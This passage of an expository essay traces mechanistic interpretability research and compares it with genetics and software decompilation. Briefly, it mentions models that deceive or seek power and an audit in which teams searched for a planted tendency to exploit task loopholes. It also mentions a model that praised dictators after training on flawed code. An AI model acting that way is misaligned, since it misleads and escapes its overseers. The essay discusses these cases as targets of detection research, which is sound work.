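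This ability appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed during the same period. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, the improvement in in-context learning shifted to that point too. The researchers also found heads that handled looser patterns, including one kind that could help with translation by matching a word to its counterpart in another language.

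Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models without ordinary neurons, but only medium and correlational for large ones. The definition of an induction head also changed between the two papers. The weights of large models were too complicated to analyse in the same way, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random text. A head that passes this test may well use the mechanism found in small models, but the test doesn't prove it.

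### More features than dimensions

Ordinary neurons remained the main obstacle, and superposition was the leading explanation for why they were so hard to label. Until 2022, however, nobody had clearly demonstrated it in a network whose true features were known. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, did so by inventing the features themselves. They trained small networks to squeeze a long list of features, x, into a shorter list of numbers, h, and then recover the original:

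h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

In the smallest case that works, the network stores two features, x₁ and x₂, in one number, h = x₁ − x₂. It recovers x₁ from the positive part of h and x₂ from the negative part.

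| x₁ | x₂ | h | Recovered x₁ | Recovered x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme fails only in the last row, when both features are present and cancel out. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the average squared error is 2p². Storing feature 1 perfectly and always guessing p for feature 2 would instead give an average squared error of p(1 − p), so sharing is better whenever p is below one third. If each feature is present 1% of the time, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.0099 without it.

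Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence on rarity when they trained networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When features were common, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the rest. As features became rarer, it first stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and then all five as the points of a pentagon. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap, so one feature at full strength also produces a reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour. A negative constant in b, followed by setting negative totals to zero, removes these false readings. A network that did not set negative totals to zero never stored more features than it had dimensions.

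The pentagon also shows how polysemantic neurons could arise. Two neurons provide only two axes, and five evenly spaced directions can't all line up with them, so at least one neuron must respond to several features. On this view, a polysemantic neuron is the wrong thing to label. But the demonstration depends on artificial features that the researchers had made rare. They wrote that it was very unclear how much of the result would carry over to real networks. Other researchers challenged the hypothesis directly in 2026.

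### Sparse autoencoders

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts to stop superposition from hiding features by training networks that don't use it. Neurons still had several meanings, even in models where only one neuron could be active at a time. To see why, suppose that exactly one of four equally common features is present, that each predicts a different next word, and that the network has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network predicts the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three words. Its average loss, the usual measure of error for language models, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the network always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training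 favours the lower loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

So they left the language model as it was and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to unpack its activations. An SAE has a long list of possible features, each with its own direction d. Given a set of activations x, it first calculates how active each feature is (f), and then tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions in those proportions:

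fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here e, c, b and d are numbers that the SAE learns. The version of the loss that Anthropic used in 2024 has two parts, which training minimises on average over many activations:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, which is small when the rebuilt activations match the originals. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is small when few features are active. The constant λ sets the balance between them. The penalty multiplies each f by the length of its direction so that training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking f and lengthening the direction to compensate.

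For example, an SAE might have one feature for each of two neurons and a third feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the neurons' activations are 0.6 and 0.8, the SAE could rebuild them perfectly from the first two features, with a penalty of 1.4λ, or from the third alone, with a penalty of λ, so the loss is lower with the third. If the language model represents that direction as a unit, the SAE has found a feature that no single neuron would have revealed. But the loss is also lower if the model represents two separate things that often occur together, in which case the SAE has merged them.

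The penalty also makes activations too small, which researchers call shrinkage. If a feature has a direction of length 1 and a true value of 1, the loss is lowest when the SAE's activation is 1 − λ/2, because lowering the activation to that point reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error.

Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Using 8 billion sets of activations, they trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. They judged that a typical feature was interpretable, unlike a typical neuron. They also checked how each feature affected the model's predictions. This was a useful test because the SAE had never used that information in training, so training did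 not force a feature's effects to match what activated it.

Researchers outside Anthropic were pursuing the same idea, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) came out a month earlier. Because two groups reached similar results, the features were less likely to be an accident of one laboratory's set-up. It was still unclear whether the method would work on a model that people actually used.

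In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Many of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the SAE | Dead features | Features left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
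| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Some were very abstract, such as one that responded both to computer code with security flaws and to discussions of such flaws. Another responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text. The response to photographs is good evidence that the feature captured something in Claude, since an SAE that had only picked up patterns in its training text would not be expected to respond to images. Anthropic later amplified this feature in a public demonstration, Golden Gate Claude.

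The method's coverage was less impressive. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. With their methods, finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude had. They also couldn't say what a perfect SAE would look like. The loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, which they described as stand-ins for interpretability because they couldn't measure it directly. The field had far more candidate features than in 2020, but no ground truth to check them against.

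### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A list of features doesn't explain how a model reaches an answer. Templeton and colleagues began to study this with a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off each active feature in turn and measured the effect on the answer, "Sacramento". The features with the largest effects were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers (Bryant's team). Yet the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th, so a list of the most active features would have missed both. Zeiler and Fergus had found a similar mismatch between activity and influence when they slid grey squares over photographs. The researchers called the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked.

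Attribution graphs turned this approach into a general method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains the technique. An SAE describes activations at one place in a model, but the researchers wanted to see how features in one layer affect those in the next. They therefore trained a "cross-layer transcoder", which replaces the model's ordinary neurons with 30 million features. This lets them calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output. They draw the features as points on a graph and the contributions as lines between them. They then remove the minor contributions and group similar features by hand.

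The introductory example was the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then named the capital of Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital. The two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". A direct line also runs from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both methods.

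The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed those for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. The best test used features from a second prompt, which asked about the state containing Oakland. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features in their place, leaving "Dallas" in the prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

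That result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised "Austin" as the answer for Dallas. The model must have had a representation of the state that later steps used, and those steps must have worked for California as well as Texas. The result doesn't show how much of the original answer came from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut. Some of the other tests also provide less support than they seem to, because the researchers held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guaranteed that some effects on earlier features would match the graph. They considered changes in the model's output the most important evidence, since the procedure didn't guarantee those.

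They also found a more surprising mechanism when the model wrote rhyming poetry. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". It had apparently chosen a rhyme in advance and built the line towards it, although training had only taught it to predict one token at a time. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

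Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said this was hard to quantify, and "satisfying" was their own judgement. The published examples came from that successful quarter, and even those captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. It also needs "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to fill the gaps between the replacement model and the original.

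For a prompt where the method works, an experienced user can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and have the overall picture in an hour or two. Testing takes further time. That is much faster than a new research project, but a safety inspector would need to know what the graph had missed. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that if their method failed to find a problem, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe. They expected to replace the transcoder with something better, and they described interpretability as pre-paradigmatic, the word Olah and colleagues had used five years earlier.

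### People, tools and money

Author and publication counts give a rough idea of how the work grew. *Zoom In* had six authors and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* had 27. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's list of its interpretability work, has four entries for 2022 and 18 for the first eleven months of 2025, though many of the later ones are short updates. People also moved between groups. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the SAE work outside Anthropic in 2023, co-wrote Anthropic's SAE paper the following year. Neel Nanda, an author of the 2021 framework, went on to lead a team at Google DeepMind.

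Olah and colleagues had invited anyone interested to join an open chat group, and later recruits had more help. In December 2021, Anthropic published exercises, informal video talks and notes on its software along with the transformer framework. Nanda created TransformerLens, a free library that lets people record and change the activations of openly available language models without writing the code for each model. Neuronpedia is a public website where people can look up SAE features and the texts that activate them. The library makes experiments easier to repeat, and the website lets outsiders check other people's feature labels. But a newcomer can't use either to determine whether an explanation is correct, so they only partly meet the requirement that a mature field's tools work for strangers.

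Training became more formal too. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, brought many people into interpretability. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and research, announced a fellowship in 2025 and published a series of guest lectures its staff had given at Stanford. Large machine-learning conferences began to host workshops on mechanistic interpretability, including ICML in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025, so researchers no longer depended on blogs and chat groups to find one another.

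The field was still small. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that it had fewer than 150 full-time researchers, though the total depends heavily on which meaning of "mechanistic" one uses and whether one counts academics who also work on other subjects. In early 2026, a Goodfire employee said on Latent Space's podcast *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* that the company had more than 40 staff, up from about ten when he joined. Not all of them were researchers, but if Ho's guess was roughly right, Goodfire employed a substantial part of the field.

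Investors had become interested by then. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reported a $50 million investment less than a year after the company's founding, with Anthropic among the investors. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* put the company's value at $1.25 billion and described its aim as understanding and editing the inside of AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) listed the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the contributors. The sum shows that investors expected people to pay for interpretability, but it is little evidence of whether the science was ready, since they were buying a share in what the company might achieve later.

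By 2026, parts of interpretability had reached the commercial stage of Shaw's scheme. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, was using a Goodfire system to detect personal information in English and Japanese text so that it didn't pass that information on to other firms. According to Latent Space, Goodfire trained the system on artificial examples because it could not use real customers' data. Such a system is appealing partly because it is cheaper than the usual alternative, which is to run a second large model to check the text. A probe can read activations that a model has already produced, with almost no delay.

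Probes, which are classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, are older than the circuits programme. Goodfire's staff said that probes could outperform features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the programme's most famous invention, at detecting personal information, harmful intent and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). A customer who wants a reliable detector has no particular reason to care whether it uses the model's true features. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic came to similar conclusions about their own priorities and turned towards practical goals. But anyone who hopes to reverse-engineer a whole network still needs to know what its parts are.

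## The view that interpretability will follow biology: read first, then edit

Some interpretability researchers expect their field to develop as genetics did. Geneticists learned to read DNA and can now edit it to treat disease. On this view, the features and circuits of the 2020s are early readings of neural networks, and precise editing will come once researchers have read enough.

### Breeding, gene editing and brain scans

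In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, the investor Roelof Botha compared the plans of Goodfire's Eric Ho to the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, and to CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Ho agreed and said people at Goodfire "think about that analogy a lot". Botha then asked whether Goodfire meant to shape models, much as exercise shapes a body without changing its DNA, or to edit them. Ho said both, and compared the work to growing a bonsai, which a gardener guides and prunes.

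Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, took the comparison further in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). He likens today's training to selective breeding. "Intentional design", Goodfire's name for using interpretability to control what a model learns from each example, would be more like genetic engineering.

Breeders choose parents by looking at the plants or animals, without working on the DNA directly. AI developers train a model, test it, change the data and train again. Both methods can produce unintended traits. Genes that lie close together usually pass to the offspring together, so a breeder who selects for one trait may bring in another. McGrath gives the similar example of a model that trains on sums written in pirate-speak and learns to talk like a pirate as well as to do arithmetic. Ho described a more alarming case to Sequoia Capital, in which researchers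 trained a model on code with security flaws and it began to praise dictators.

Intentional design may be closer to marker-assisted breeding, in which breeders read a few stretches of each seedling's DNA and keep the seedlings that carry the genes they want, without editing anything. In intentional design, training similarly produces candidate changes, and developers use interpretability to choose among them. Breeders can select seedlings with a handful of known markers, which fits McGrath's view that useful control doesn't require a complete understanding of the model. McGrath says developers can already detect and shape broad traits such as caution or verbosity.

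In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably find most serious problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. A doctor may use an MRI to diagnose a disease, prescribe a drug, and then scan again to see whether the drug is working. Developers would similarly scan a model, try to fix any problems with ordinary training methods, and scan it again. This proposal is more modest than Botha's because it requires good reading but no editing of chosen parts.

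Amodei also explains that people look to biology because networks are grown. Developers set the conditions, much as a gardener chooses the species, water and trellis but can't say where each leaf will go.

Doctors trust MRI partly because surgeons and pathologists have checked scans against tissue, though brain imaging has still produced some spurious findings. The nearest equivalent for a network is checking findings against a planted flaw. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some of them making good use of interpretability tools. The test was fair because the answer was known in advance. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that training produced by accident, and the result doesn't show that the teams needed the tools.

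### Complete access and unlimited experiments

Supporters of the comparison argue that interpretability should progress faster than biology did. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Ho points out that biologists have made remarkable progress despite relying on indirect and imperfect measurements. Interpretability researchers can record every activation, trace any computation and run as many controlled experiments as their computing power allows. Ho told Sequoia Capital that people who come to the field from neuroscience are used to spending a great deal of time to get any signal from a single neuron.

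The staircase network illustrates the advantage. Testing neuron B meant setting it to zero and rerunning the same four inputs with every weight unchanged. Geneticists can't rerun a patient's life with one gene changed, so they have to rely on inbred mice, cells in a dish, and comparisons between people who differ in thousands of other ways.

For some networks, researchers can also check part of their reading against known facts. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, was trained on DNA from all kinds of organisms to predict the next letter in a sequence. Goodfire's researchers found that they could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the model's activations. Biologists had worked out that tree independently, which gave the researchers some ground truth of a kind they rarely have for a language model.

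Complete access may be less useful than it seems. Anyone who trains a network has all of its weights from the start, roughly the equivalent of an organism's complete DNA sequence. Geneticists took decades to reach that point and can now sequence DNA cheaply, but they still don't know what most of the variation in the sequence means. The advantage Ho describes is therefore greatest at a stage that genetics has already passed. Unlimited experiments are a better reason for optimism because they help with interpreting what has been read, which geneticists still struggle to do.

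Ho admitted in the interview that Goodfire hadn't "quite cracked" precise edits that keep a model useful without unintended side effects.

### Editing DNA before reading it

In genetics, an important early proposal for editing DNA came before anyone had a practical way to read it, so "read first, then edit" describes that history poorly. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the proposal to November 1969, when Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford, suggested joining genes from different organisms and growing them in bacteria, which could then make useful substances such as human hormones.

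An enzyme called EcoRI made the joining easy. It cuts DNA wherever it meets the letters GAATTC. DNA has two strands, with A always opposite T and G always opposite C, so the opposite strand also reads GAATTC, in the other direction. The enzyme cuts each strand between the G and the first A, which leaves two overhanging ends:

```
...G        AATTC...
...CTTAA        G...
```

EcoRI leaves matching ends on all the DNA it cuts, whatever species the DNA comes from. If a biologist mixes two cut pieces, their ends stick together, and a second enzyme can seal the join. Janet Mertz and Ronald Davis discovered this at Stanford in 1972, when virus DNA they had cut closed into circles at low temperatures. Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory supplied the enzyme, recalls in an interview with Gitschier in *Wonderful Life* that his group was still working out the six DNA letters at the cut when they heard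 that the ends were sticky.

In March 1973, Boyer and Stanley Cohen joined two pieces of bacterial DNA and got bacteria to copy the result. By October, they and John Morrow, another Stanford student, had done the same with frog DNA. The bacteria also transcribed the frog DNA into RNA, the first step in making a protein from a gene.

Practical sequencing arrived in 1977. *The sequence of sequencers*, a history of the technology, describes Frederick Sanger's method as the major breakthrough. The method copies a stretch of DNA many times while mixing in a few altered letters that stop the copying. This produces copies of every possible length, each ending in a known letter, and sorting them by length gives the sequence.

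Biologists were engineering genes before anyone had sequenced the human genome. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, engineered human insulin in 1978. The insulin went on sale in October 1982, according to *Recombinant DNA the Bio-Revolution, Between Promise, Hurdles, and Achievements* (El-Gewely, 2025). The Human Genome Project began almost eight years later.

These early editors did have to read first, but only the part they were working on. Insulin is a small protein, a chain of 51 units called amino acids, and Sanger had worked out their order by 1955. Genentech could therefore build an artificial gene for it without knowing anything about the rest of the human genome. This is good evidence for McGrath's claim that useful control doesn't have to wait for complete understanding.

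But biologists who edited DNA without reading much of it could not say what an edited organism would do. Mertz had planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene. Mertz gave up the plan, and later sterilised the joined DNA in an autoclave instead of testing it in bacteria. Other biologists then called for a voluntary pause in some experiments, and a conference at Asilomar in California drew up safety guidelines in 1975.

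Full reading became more important once biologists wanted to edit human cells. CRISPR uses a guide molecule to lead a cutting protein, Cas9, to a matching stretch of about 20 letters, but Cas9 sometimes cuts where a few of the letters differ. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 20-letter sequences, and 32,551 of them differ from a given guide by at most three letters. Counting both strands, the human genome has about 6 billion places where a match could start. If its letters were in random order, the expected number of near matches would be:

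6 billion × 32,551 ÷ 1.1 trillion ≈ 180

Cas9 also needs two particular letters beside the match, which reduces the number to about 11. Real genomes aren't random, so the number for an actual guide may be much higher or lower. Only someone with the whole sequence can list the places to check. Of the five marks of maturity, full reading contributed most to edits with known side effects.

### What the complete sequence left unexplained

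The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003. The United States spent about $2.7 billion on it, including money for new technology, research on other organisms and work on ethics. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that the first human sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion. That sequence covered 92% of the genome. Researchers did not fill the last gaps until March 2022, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*.

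Later genomes became much cheaper to sequence, partly because laboratories could use the first one as a guide for ordering the pieces. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* gives a recent figure of about $500 per genome.

| Date | Sequence | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2003 | First human genome | $500 million to $1 billion |
| 2003 | A second one of similar quality (hypothetical) | $50 million |
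| 2006 | High-quality draft | $14 million |
| Mid-2015 | High-quality draft | Just over $4,000 |
| Late 2015 | High-quality draft | Under $1,500 |
| Recent | One genome | $500 |

After sequencing the human genome, biologists still didn't know how many genes it contained. In the decade before 2001, most estimates fell between 50,000 and 100,000. *CHESS*, a gene catalogue, lists the later figures. One of the two 2001 papers that published the genome reported 31,000 genes, and the other reported 26,588 plus about 12,000 doubtful ones. The estimate fell to 24,000 in 2004, 20,500 in 2007 and 19,000 in 2014. *The status of the human gene catalogue* (Amaral, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues, 2023) put it at just under 20,000.

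Biologists understand protein-coding genes better than any other kind, but the catalogues of human genes still disagree about which genes these are. *The state of the human coding gene catalogues* (Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress, 2025) compared the three main catalogues. Together they list 21,871 coding genes but disagree about 2,603, almost one in eight, about the same proportion as in 2018. Some of this disagreement is bookkeeping, and without two groups of genes that the catalogues treat differently, the number of disagreements has fallen by about a third since 2018. Some of the rest will be hard to resolve, because nobody can prove that a stretch of DNA never codes for a protein.

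Biologists know much less about genes that produce RNA but no protein. Most of those catalogued have no known function, and Amaral and colleagues describe a problem with how genes are defined. By convention, overlapping RNA copies belong to the same gene. Newer methods find so many copies running from one gene into the next that this rule could eventually leave a single "super gene" on each chromosome, making the definition useless.

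Geneticists have done much useful work without settling these questions, which should encourage researchers who can't agree on what a feature is. But the numbers in interpretability are much rougher. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the millions of features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet are probably a small fraction of the total.

Variants, the places where one person's DNA differs from another's, are a harder test of whether geneticists can read what they have sequenced. ClinVar is a public database of what laboratories know about variants and health. *A comparative survey of functional evidence use in hearing and vision loss genetics* (2026) reports that by July 2025, ClinVar listed more than 2 million variants, 57% of its entries, as having uncertain or conflicting effects. One reason is that most variants are rare. The American College of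 Medical Genetics and Genomics notes that 78% of the variants in the database were each submitted by only one laboratory, so doctors have probably seen most of them in only one person.

Large-scale experiments can help a lot. *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* (2026) describes a research consortium that measured the effects of 62,215 variants in ten genes, collected other laboratories' measurements for 30 more genes, and combined the results with computer predictions. The consortium could then classify 75% of the 16,115 uncertain variants in those 40 genes as harmful or harmless, with an error rate below 1%. This is probably the best evidence from genetics for Ho's argument, because experiments on that scale are much easier to run on a network than on cells. But the 40 genes are only 1% of those that matter in the clinic, and the consortium sorted the variants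 into two classes without having to explain how the harmful ones cause disease.

Goodfire has tried to provide such explanations by applying interpretability to genetics. Its paper *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* (2026) describes a probe trained on Evo 2's activations to predict which variants cause disease. The probe scores a harmful variant higher than a harmless one 99.7% of the time. Other probes estimate which biological functions a variant disrupts, and a language model turns their results into a written explanation.

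The 99.7% figure applies to variants with known classifications, and the 2 million uncertain ones may well be harder. The evidence for the explanations is weaker. The explanations scored 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those written without Evo 2, but the test covered only 154 variants and a language model graded them. Goodfire calls the explanations hypotheses that need experiments, and points out that the probes can detect only mechanisms that biologists already know.

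Some biologists have in turn borrowed from neural networks. *Using Claude for science communication* (Nerlich, 2024) discusses a proposal by Kevin Mitchell and Nick Cheney that the genome is more like a generative neural network than a blueprint. On their account, evolution has stored a compressed description of the organism in its DNA, and development unpacks it through many interacting genes. If they are right, a single gene may be as hard to interpret on its own as a single polysemantic neuron, and the comparison with interpretability can't treat genetics as the simpler case.

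### Sickle-cell disease, from cause to treatment

Sickle-cell disease shows how long it can take to repair a fault after reading it, even under favourable conditions. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. In people with the disease, it clumps into stiff fibres after releasing its oxygen and bends the cells into a sickle shape. The bent cells block small blood vessels and cause severe pain and organ damage.

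Linus Pauling and colleagues showed in *Sickle Cell Anemia, a Molecular Disease* (1949) that patients' haemoglobin moves differently in an electric field, so the molecule had to be abnormal. By 1957 Vernon Ingram had found that it has valine in place of one glutamic acid. The substitution is at the sixth of the 146 amino acids in each of haemoglobin's two beta chains. Biologists later traced it to a change in one letter of DNA, from GAG to GTG.

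In late 2023, British and American regulators approved Casgevy, the first CRISPR therapy, for sickle-cell disease, whose cause doctors had known for 66 years. Conde (2019), in *Programming Biology*, had cited the disease as a promising early example of "writing" to biology. But Casgevy edits a different part of the genome and leaves the faulty letter in the sickle-cell gene unchanged.

The idea came from the physician Janet Watson, who noticed in 1948 that the red cells of newborns with the sickle-cell fault rarely sickled. She suggested that fetal haemoglobin, which people make before birth, protected them. It has gamma chains in place of beta chains, so the fault doesn't affect it. Adults might be protected too if their bodies kept making it, but nobody knew what turned it off.

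In 2007 and 2008, researchers compared the genomes of people with high and low levels of fetal haemoglobin and found that variants in a gene called BCL11A affected the level. Further experiments showed that this gene's protein suppresses fetal haemoglobin. Disabling BCL11A everywhere would be harmful because other cells need it, but in 2013 researchers identified an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that boosts BCL11A specifically in developing red blood cells.

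Doctors collect a patient's blood-forming stem cells, and technicians use CRISPR to cut the enhancer. The cells rejoin the cut ends imperfectly, which damages the enhancer. The patient has chemotherapy to make room in the bone marrow and then receives the edited cells. These produce red blood cells with less BCL11A and therefore more fetal haemoglobin. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients with long enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

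Cas9 is better at breaking a stretch of DNA than correcting it. To change the faulty T back to an A after a cut, the cell would have to copy a template supplied with the Cas9, and blood-forming stem cells do this less reliably than they make imperfect repairs. Cuts in the wrong places were also a concern. Before approving the therapy, the US regulator asked outside experts whether the company had searched for them thoroughly enough.

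Biologists located the haemoglobin fault behind sickle-cell disease in 1957, but found BCL11A's role only about fifty years later, with genome-wide data. Casgevy acts on BCL11A, so studying the haemoglobin gene alone would never have revealed where to edit. The case therefore supports reading widely before editing. Similarly, a researcher who traces a model's false answer to particular features may have to correct it by changing others. Sickle-cell disease is also one of the easiest cases in genetics, since many common diseases involve hundreds of genes.

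### Standard parts for living cells

Genetic engineers have also tried to make biology more like engineering. Drew Endy's *Foundations for Engineering Biology* (2005) proposed that synthetic biology, the design of new biological systems, should borrow three practices from engineering. The first was to use standard parts, such as stretches of DNA that switch a gene on at a known strength. The second was to separate design from construction, so that the person who plans a system doesn't have to build its DNA. The third was to use layers of abstraction, so that somebody combining genetic devices can ignore individual letters of DNA, just as a programmer ignores transistors.

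The Massachusetts Institute of Technology already ran a registry of such parts, many of them with standard ends that let users snap them together. Conde compared parts of this kind to Lego blocks. Five years after Endy's article, *Nature* published Roberta Kwok's *Five Hard Truths for Synthetic Biology* (2010), which reported why the blocks often didn't work:

- Nobody had properly measured many of the parts, and their behaviour could change with the type of cell or the laboratory conditions.
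- Parts that worked separately could behave unpredictably together.
- Large systems took too long to build and test.
- New parts could interfere with the cell that hosted them.
- Random variation between cells could upset a system that worked on average.

Kwok's article also described one of the field's best-known successes, yeast that makes an ingredient for the malaria drug artemisinin. Jay Keasling, who led the work, estimated that it had taken about 150 person-years, including time spent finding the relevant genes and adjusting parts to control them. This work was closer to Shaw's craft stage than to assembling a product from parts in a catalogue.

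Synthetic biologists replied that they could measure parts under standard conditions, test many versions at once instead of predicting the best, and choose parts that interact as little as possible with the rest of the cell. Endy and Adam Arkin had just set up a facility called BIOFAB to measure parts. By 2013 its researchers had a set of parts for *E. coli* that brought a gene's activity to within a factor of two of the target about 93% of the time.

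A program called Cello went further in 2016. Its users describe a logic circuit in a language adapted from chip design, and the program writes a DNA sequence for it. Such a circuit can compute functions like the staircase rule (on when exactly one switch is up), with two chemicals as the switches. Cello's developers built 60 circuits for *E. coli* exactly as the program had designed them. Of these, 45 gave the right output for every combination of inputs, and 92% of all the outputs were correct.

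Those results answer the complaint about unpredictable circuits quite well, at least for small circuits in one well-studied bacterium. Synthetic biology has not yet achieved its wider goal. *A New Beginning of Rational Design* (2026) still describes the field as seeking to turn the logic of life into predictable, independent modules.

Cello's parts were reliable because its developers had insulated them from their surroundings, so that each behaved the same way in different circuits. They didn't find such parts in nature by sequencing more DNA. If trained networks don't contain cleanly separable parts either, reading them better won't be enough to produce such parts, and AI developers may have to train networks in ways that create them.

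## The view that a network is a program to be decompiled and debugged

Cello works like a compiler, a program that translates readable code into a form a machine can run. Many interpretability researchers describe their work as running a compiler backwards. They treat a trained network as a working program that nobody can read, and hope to recover something like its source code. Bereska and Gavves describe the ideal result as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). A programmer with such a specification could debug a network much like any other software.

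### Binaries, processors and variables

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) gives the fullest version of the comparison. A compiler turns source code into a binary, a long string of numbers for a processor to run, and usually discards the names that programmers gave their variables. Olah matches the parts of such a program with the parts of a network. The last column of the table applies the same terms to the staircase network.

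| Computer program | Neural network | Staircase network |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Weights | The twelve numbers |
| Processor | Architecture | Neurons that multiply, add and turn negative totals into zero |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations | The values of A, B and C for one setting of the switches |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction | B, which is 1 when both switches are up |
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | Working out the rule for the light |

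Someone who decompiled the staircase network might write:

```
raised = x + y
both = 1 if raised == 2 else 0
light = raised - 2 * both
```

Neuron C is missing because it has no effect on the output. Programmers call this dead code, and compilers often remove it.

Olah's main argument for reading weights is that nobody can understand a large network by trying all its inputs. With forty switches, the staircase light would have about a trillion settings, but three neurons could still compute the rule. If r is the number of raised switches, then:

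light = max(0, r) − 2·max(0, r − 1) + max(0, r − 2)

This gives 1 when r is 1 and 0 for every other number of switches. The network would have 126 weights, and anyone who understood them would know the output for all trillion settings without testing any. Programmers understand large programs in the same way, by reading a description of limited length. Olah points out that an operating system's binary is also enormous, yet people often eventually understand such programs.

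To understand the description, however, they need to identify its variables. The line `y = x + 5` means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. A weight is similar, because it only describes how one activation affects a later one. Reverse engineers first divide a program's memory into variables, then use the program's operations to work out what each one represents. Olah therefore argues that finding understandable features is probably the central task of mechanistic interpretability.

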